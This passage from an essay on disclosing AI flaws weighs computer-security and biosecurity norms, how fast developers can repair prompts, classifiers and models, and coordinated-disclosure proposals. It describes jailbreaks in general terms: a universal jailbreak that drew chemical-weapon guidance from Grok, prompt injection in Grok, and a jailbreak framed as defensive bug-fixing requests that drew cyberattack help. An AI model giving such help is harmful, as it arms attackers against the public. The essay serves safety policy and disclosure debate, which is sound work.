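Barton-Cooper had a similar experience with xAI. In October 2025 he emailed the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that Grok had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. In 2024 Rehberger had spent several weeks answering xAI's questions, but the company then closed all his reports as "Informational".

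xAI had published Grok's prompts by the time Barton-Cooper wrote, so publishing instructions doesn't guarantee that a company will listen to outsiders. It responded much faster in July 2025, when its failures were in the news. Publicity may have done more than the published text to bring about those repairs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also fear lawsuits, since a record that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. Both look for such flaws professionally, so they would benefit from easier reporting, and the companies might describe these exchanges differently. But Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers, and even he reports that companies dispute how severe its findings are and decide for themselves when to fix the flaws.

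### The comparison with biosecurity

A stronger reply from supporters of secrecy is that a company may be unable to repair an AI model even if it wants to. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) argues that developers tend to patch the specific attack they have seen and may leave many similar routes open. Grok's early problems fit this description. In December 2024, Rehberger reported that Grok was vulnerable to prompt injection, and two months later Stelzer found that the new Grok 3 still was.

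Some weaknesses are hard to separate from a model's useful abilities. In June 2026 the US government reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks. Willison quotes a comment saying the prompts worked because they were defensive requests like those programmers make when fixing bugs. On this view, Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

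If a developer can't fix a flaw, publicising it helps attackers and gives the developer little to act on. Hall and colleagues report that Sam Marks asked, for this reason, whether biosecurity is a better comparison for AI than computer security.

Jeff Kaufman's *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023) contrasts how the two fields treat dangerous discoveries. Computer security researchers try to break new systems, build tools that find more flaws, and publish detailed accounts so that others can learn the methods. They may keep a flaw quiet, typically for up to about 90 days, so that the maker can fix it. In the part of biosecurity where Kaufman works, people discourage each other from looking for new ways to cause harm and often stay silent about the ones they find.

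Kaufman traces the difference to what people can do once they know about a flaw. A software company can repair its product, other programmers can avoid the same mistake, and users usually have affordable ways to protect themselves. In biology, no company is responsible for the human body, a specific remedy can take years to develop, and protecting everyone may be extremely expensive.

Kaufman explains the biosecurity view to programmers by asking them to imagine a world where nobody ever developed computer security. Driverless cars and robot surgeons there run on old, insecure code that nobody remembers how to maintain. People with the right skills could cause immense destruction, but they prefer to do other things. Suddenly teaching everyone to find and publish flaws in that world would be disastrous.

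A chatbot that runs on its developer's computers is much easier to repair than a human body, and in one respect even easier than ordinary software. Schneier reports that when the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used for websites, fixed two critical flaws, they had to urge every user to install the update. A company such as Anthropic, by contrast, can change a prompt or classifier for all its users at once. But when a company releases a model for anyone to download, it can't force people to update their copies, so Kaufman's comparison with biology fits those models better.

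Other AI developers can also learn from a published flaw, as programmers learn from published software flaws. Members of the public are less able to protect themselves. A business can stop using an unreliable chatbot, but avoiding a chatbot doesn't protect anyone from a weapon it helped someone else build.

That last point limits a reply from Nicholas Carlini, who has spent his adult life finding flaws in computer systems. In *Why I attack*, he argues that the harder a flaw is to patch, the stronger the case for publishing it immediately, because telling only a few people achieves little if they can't do anything about it. This is persuasive when publication lets people stop relying on an unsafe system, but less so when the likely victims don't use the system.

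Secrecy may not work well in biology either. In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, Schneier discusses two studies of the H5N1 flu virus that *Science* and *Nature* published after a long debate about terrorism. He argues from the history of cryptography that neither deleting technical details nor restricting exports would keep such research from people who would misuse it, partly because computers can't store it securely enough. He says he can't judge the biological danger, so his argument is about whether secrecy is practical, not how much harm publication would do.

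*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) takes a position between the two. It concludes that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security, but recommends comparing AI with several fields instead of just one. The paper is about publishing AI research. Research on a new technique can give attackers an ability they lacked, whereas a refusal rule mostly tells them what a company forbids.

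Biosecurity also has institutions that AI lacks. *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* points to treaties, disease-reporting standards and protocols for handling pathogens safely, and notes that AI has no central body to receive reports. A biologist who decides not to publicize a danger may still have an authority to report it to, but if an AI researcher keeps quiet about a jailbreak, the people who could fix it may never hear about it.

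Biologists can read the protocols for handling dangerous pathogens, even though some of their colleagues won't discuss how to make a pathogen more harmful. The comparison with biology is therefore a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks and hazardous technical details, but not to hide a model's general rules.

### How quickly developers can change each layer

Changes in 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers can alter the text around a model much faster than the model itself.

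| Layer | Pace of change | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | xAI changed Grok 4's within a week of release | Tendencies the model learned in training |
| Classifier | Disputed, with no agreed figures | Similar attacks in a different form |
| Model spec | Models may take up to three months to catch up with OpenAI's text | Behaviour that training failed to change |
| Trained model | Weeks or months of training; xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July | Weaknesses the new model shares with the old one |

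Companies can change monitoring triggers even faster. In an emergency they can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with its o4-mini update, but legitimate users then lose access too.

Classifiers are the most disputed layer. Google says fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. They want an independent body to publish how long each repair takes, which would help settle the argument.

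The difference matters because there may be many flaws. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Suppose a model has 200 and the developer repairs one a week. If each repair stops only one jailbreak, repairing them all takes almost four years. If each repair also stops 49 similar jailbreaks, it takes four weeks. In the slow case, reporting flaws hardly reduces the number available to attackers, but hiding any single flaw also achieves little, because attackers can use another.

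Most of the faults that people find by reading an AI system's instructions are in the parts of the system that are easiest to change. If a published prompt includes an instruction to protect the reputation of the model's owner, the company can delete that line the same day. Jailbreaks are harder to fix, but people discover them by experimenting on the product, whether or not the company has published its rules.

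Detailed refusal policies are the exception. Suppose a company trains its model to discuss a toxin with anyone who claims a certain qualification, and publishes that policy. An attacker could claim the qualification at once, while the company might need months to retrain the model. The company could block such questions with a classifier in the meantime, but that would also block real experts. Slow repair is a good reason to withhold the exact condition in such policies until the company can check the qualification.

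### Telling the developer first

In computer security, a compromise between silence and immediate publication is often called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the developer a limited time to fix it, and then publishes. Since 1988, the coordination centre CERT/CC has received such reports, helped the affected companies agree on repairs, and then published advisories. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) write in *Securing AI* that disclosure practices developed over 40 years have often shortened the time between discovering a flaw and fixing it.

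The deadline gives a company a reason to act, but non-disclosure agreements can remove that pressure. Anthropic's main reward programme forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Its newer programme, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, lets anyone submit a report without signing an agreement, settle a publication date with Anthropic, and warn other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic created the newer programme because of the pressure that followed the government's action against Fable 5, and they want the same terms for jailbreaks that help with chemical and biological weapons.

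Under their proposal, researchers would still keep the exact prompts and harmful answers private. They could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or the deadline had passed, and could tell governments earlier. An independent clearing house would judge how serious each jailbreak was and notify every affected company. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, though the tool depends on the companies' cooperation.

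AI is making long embargoes harder to keep. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), Kaufman describes Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system. Hyunwoo Kim noticed that the first repairs were insufficient and publicly shared a better one, but told only a closed list of engineers why it mattered. Someone else saw the public change, worked out why it mattered and announced it. Kaufman now favours very short embargoes. Willy goes further in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a 2026 discussion among open-source developers, arguing that embargoes now harm security because users stay exposed while anyone with a small model and some persistence can find the same flaw.

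The Grok 4 prompt changes took less than a week, so a short embargo would have been enough. For a flaw that requires retraining, which takes longer, a researcher could announce that the flaw exists but keep the method private for longer while the company adds a temporary filter.

A company could also release its instructions in stages. It could show a new refusal policy to outside testers, fix the loopholes they find, and publish the policy on a date it had announced in advance. Announcing the date would make it harder for the company to keep delaying publication by saying that one more flaw needs fixing.
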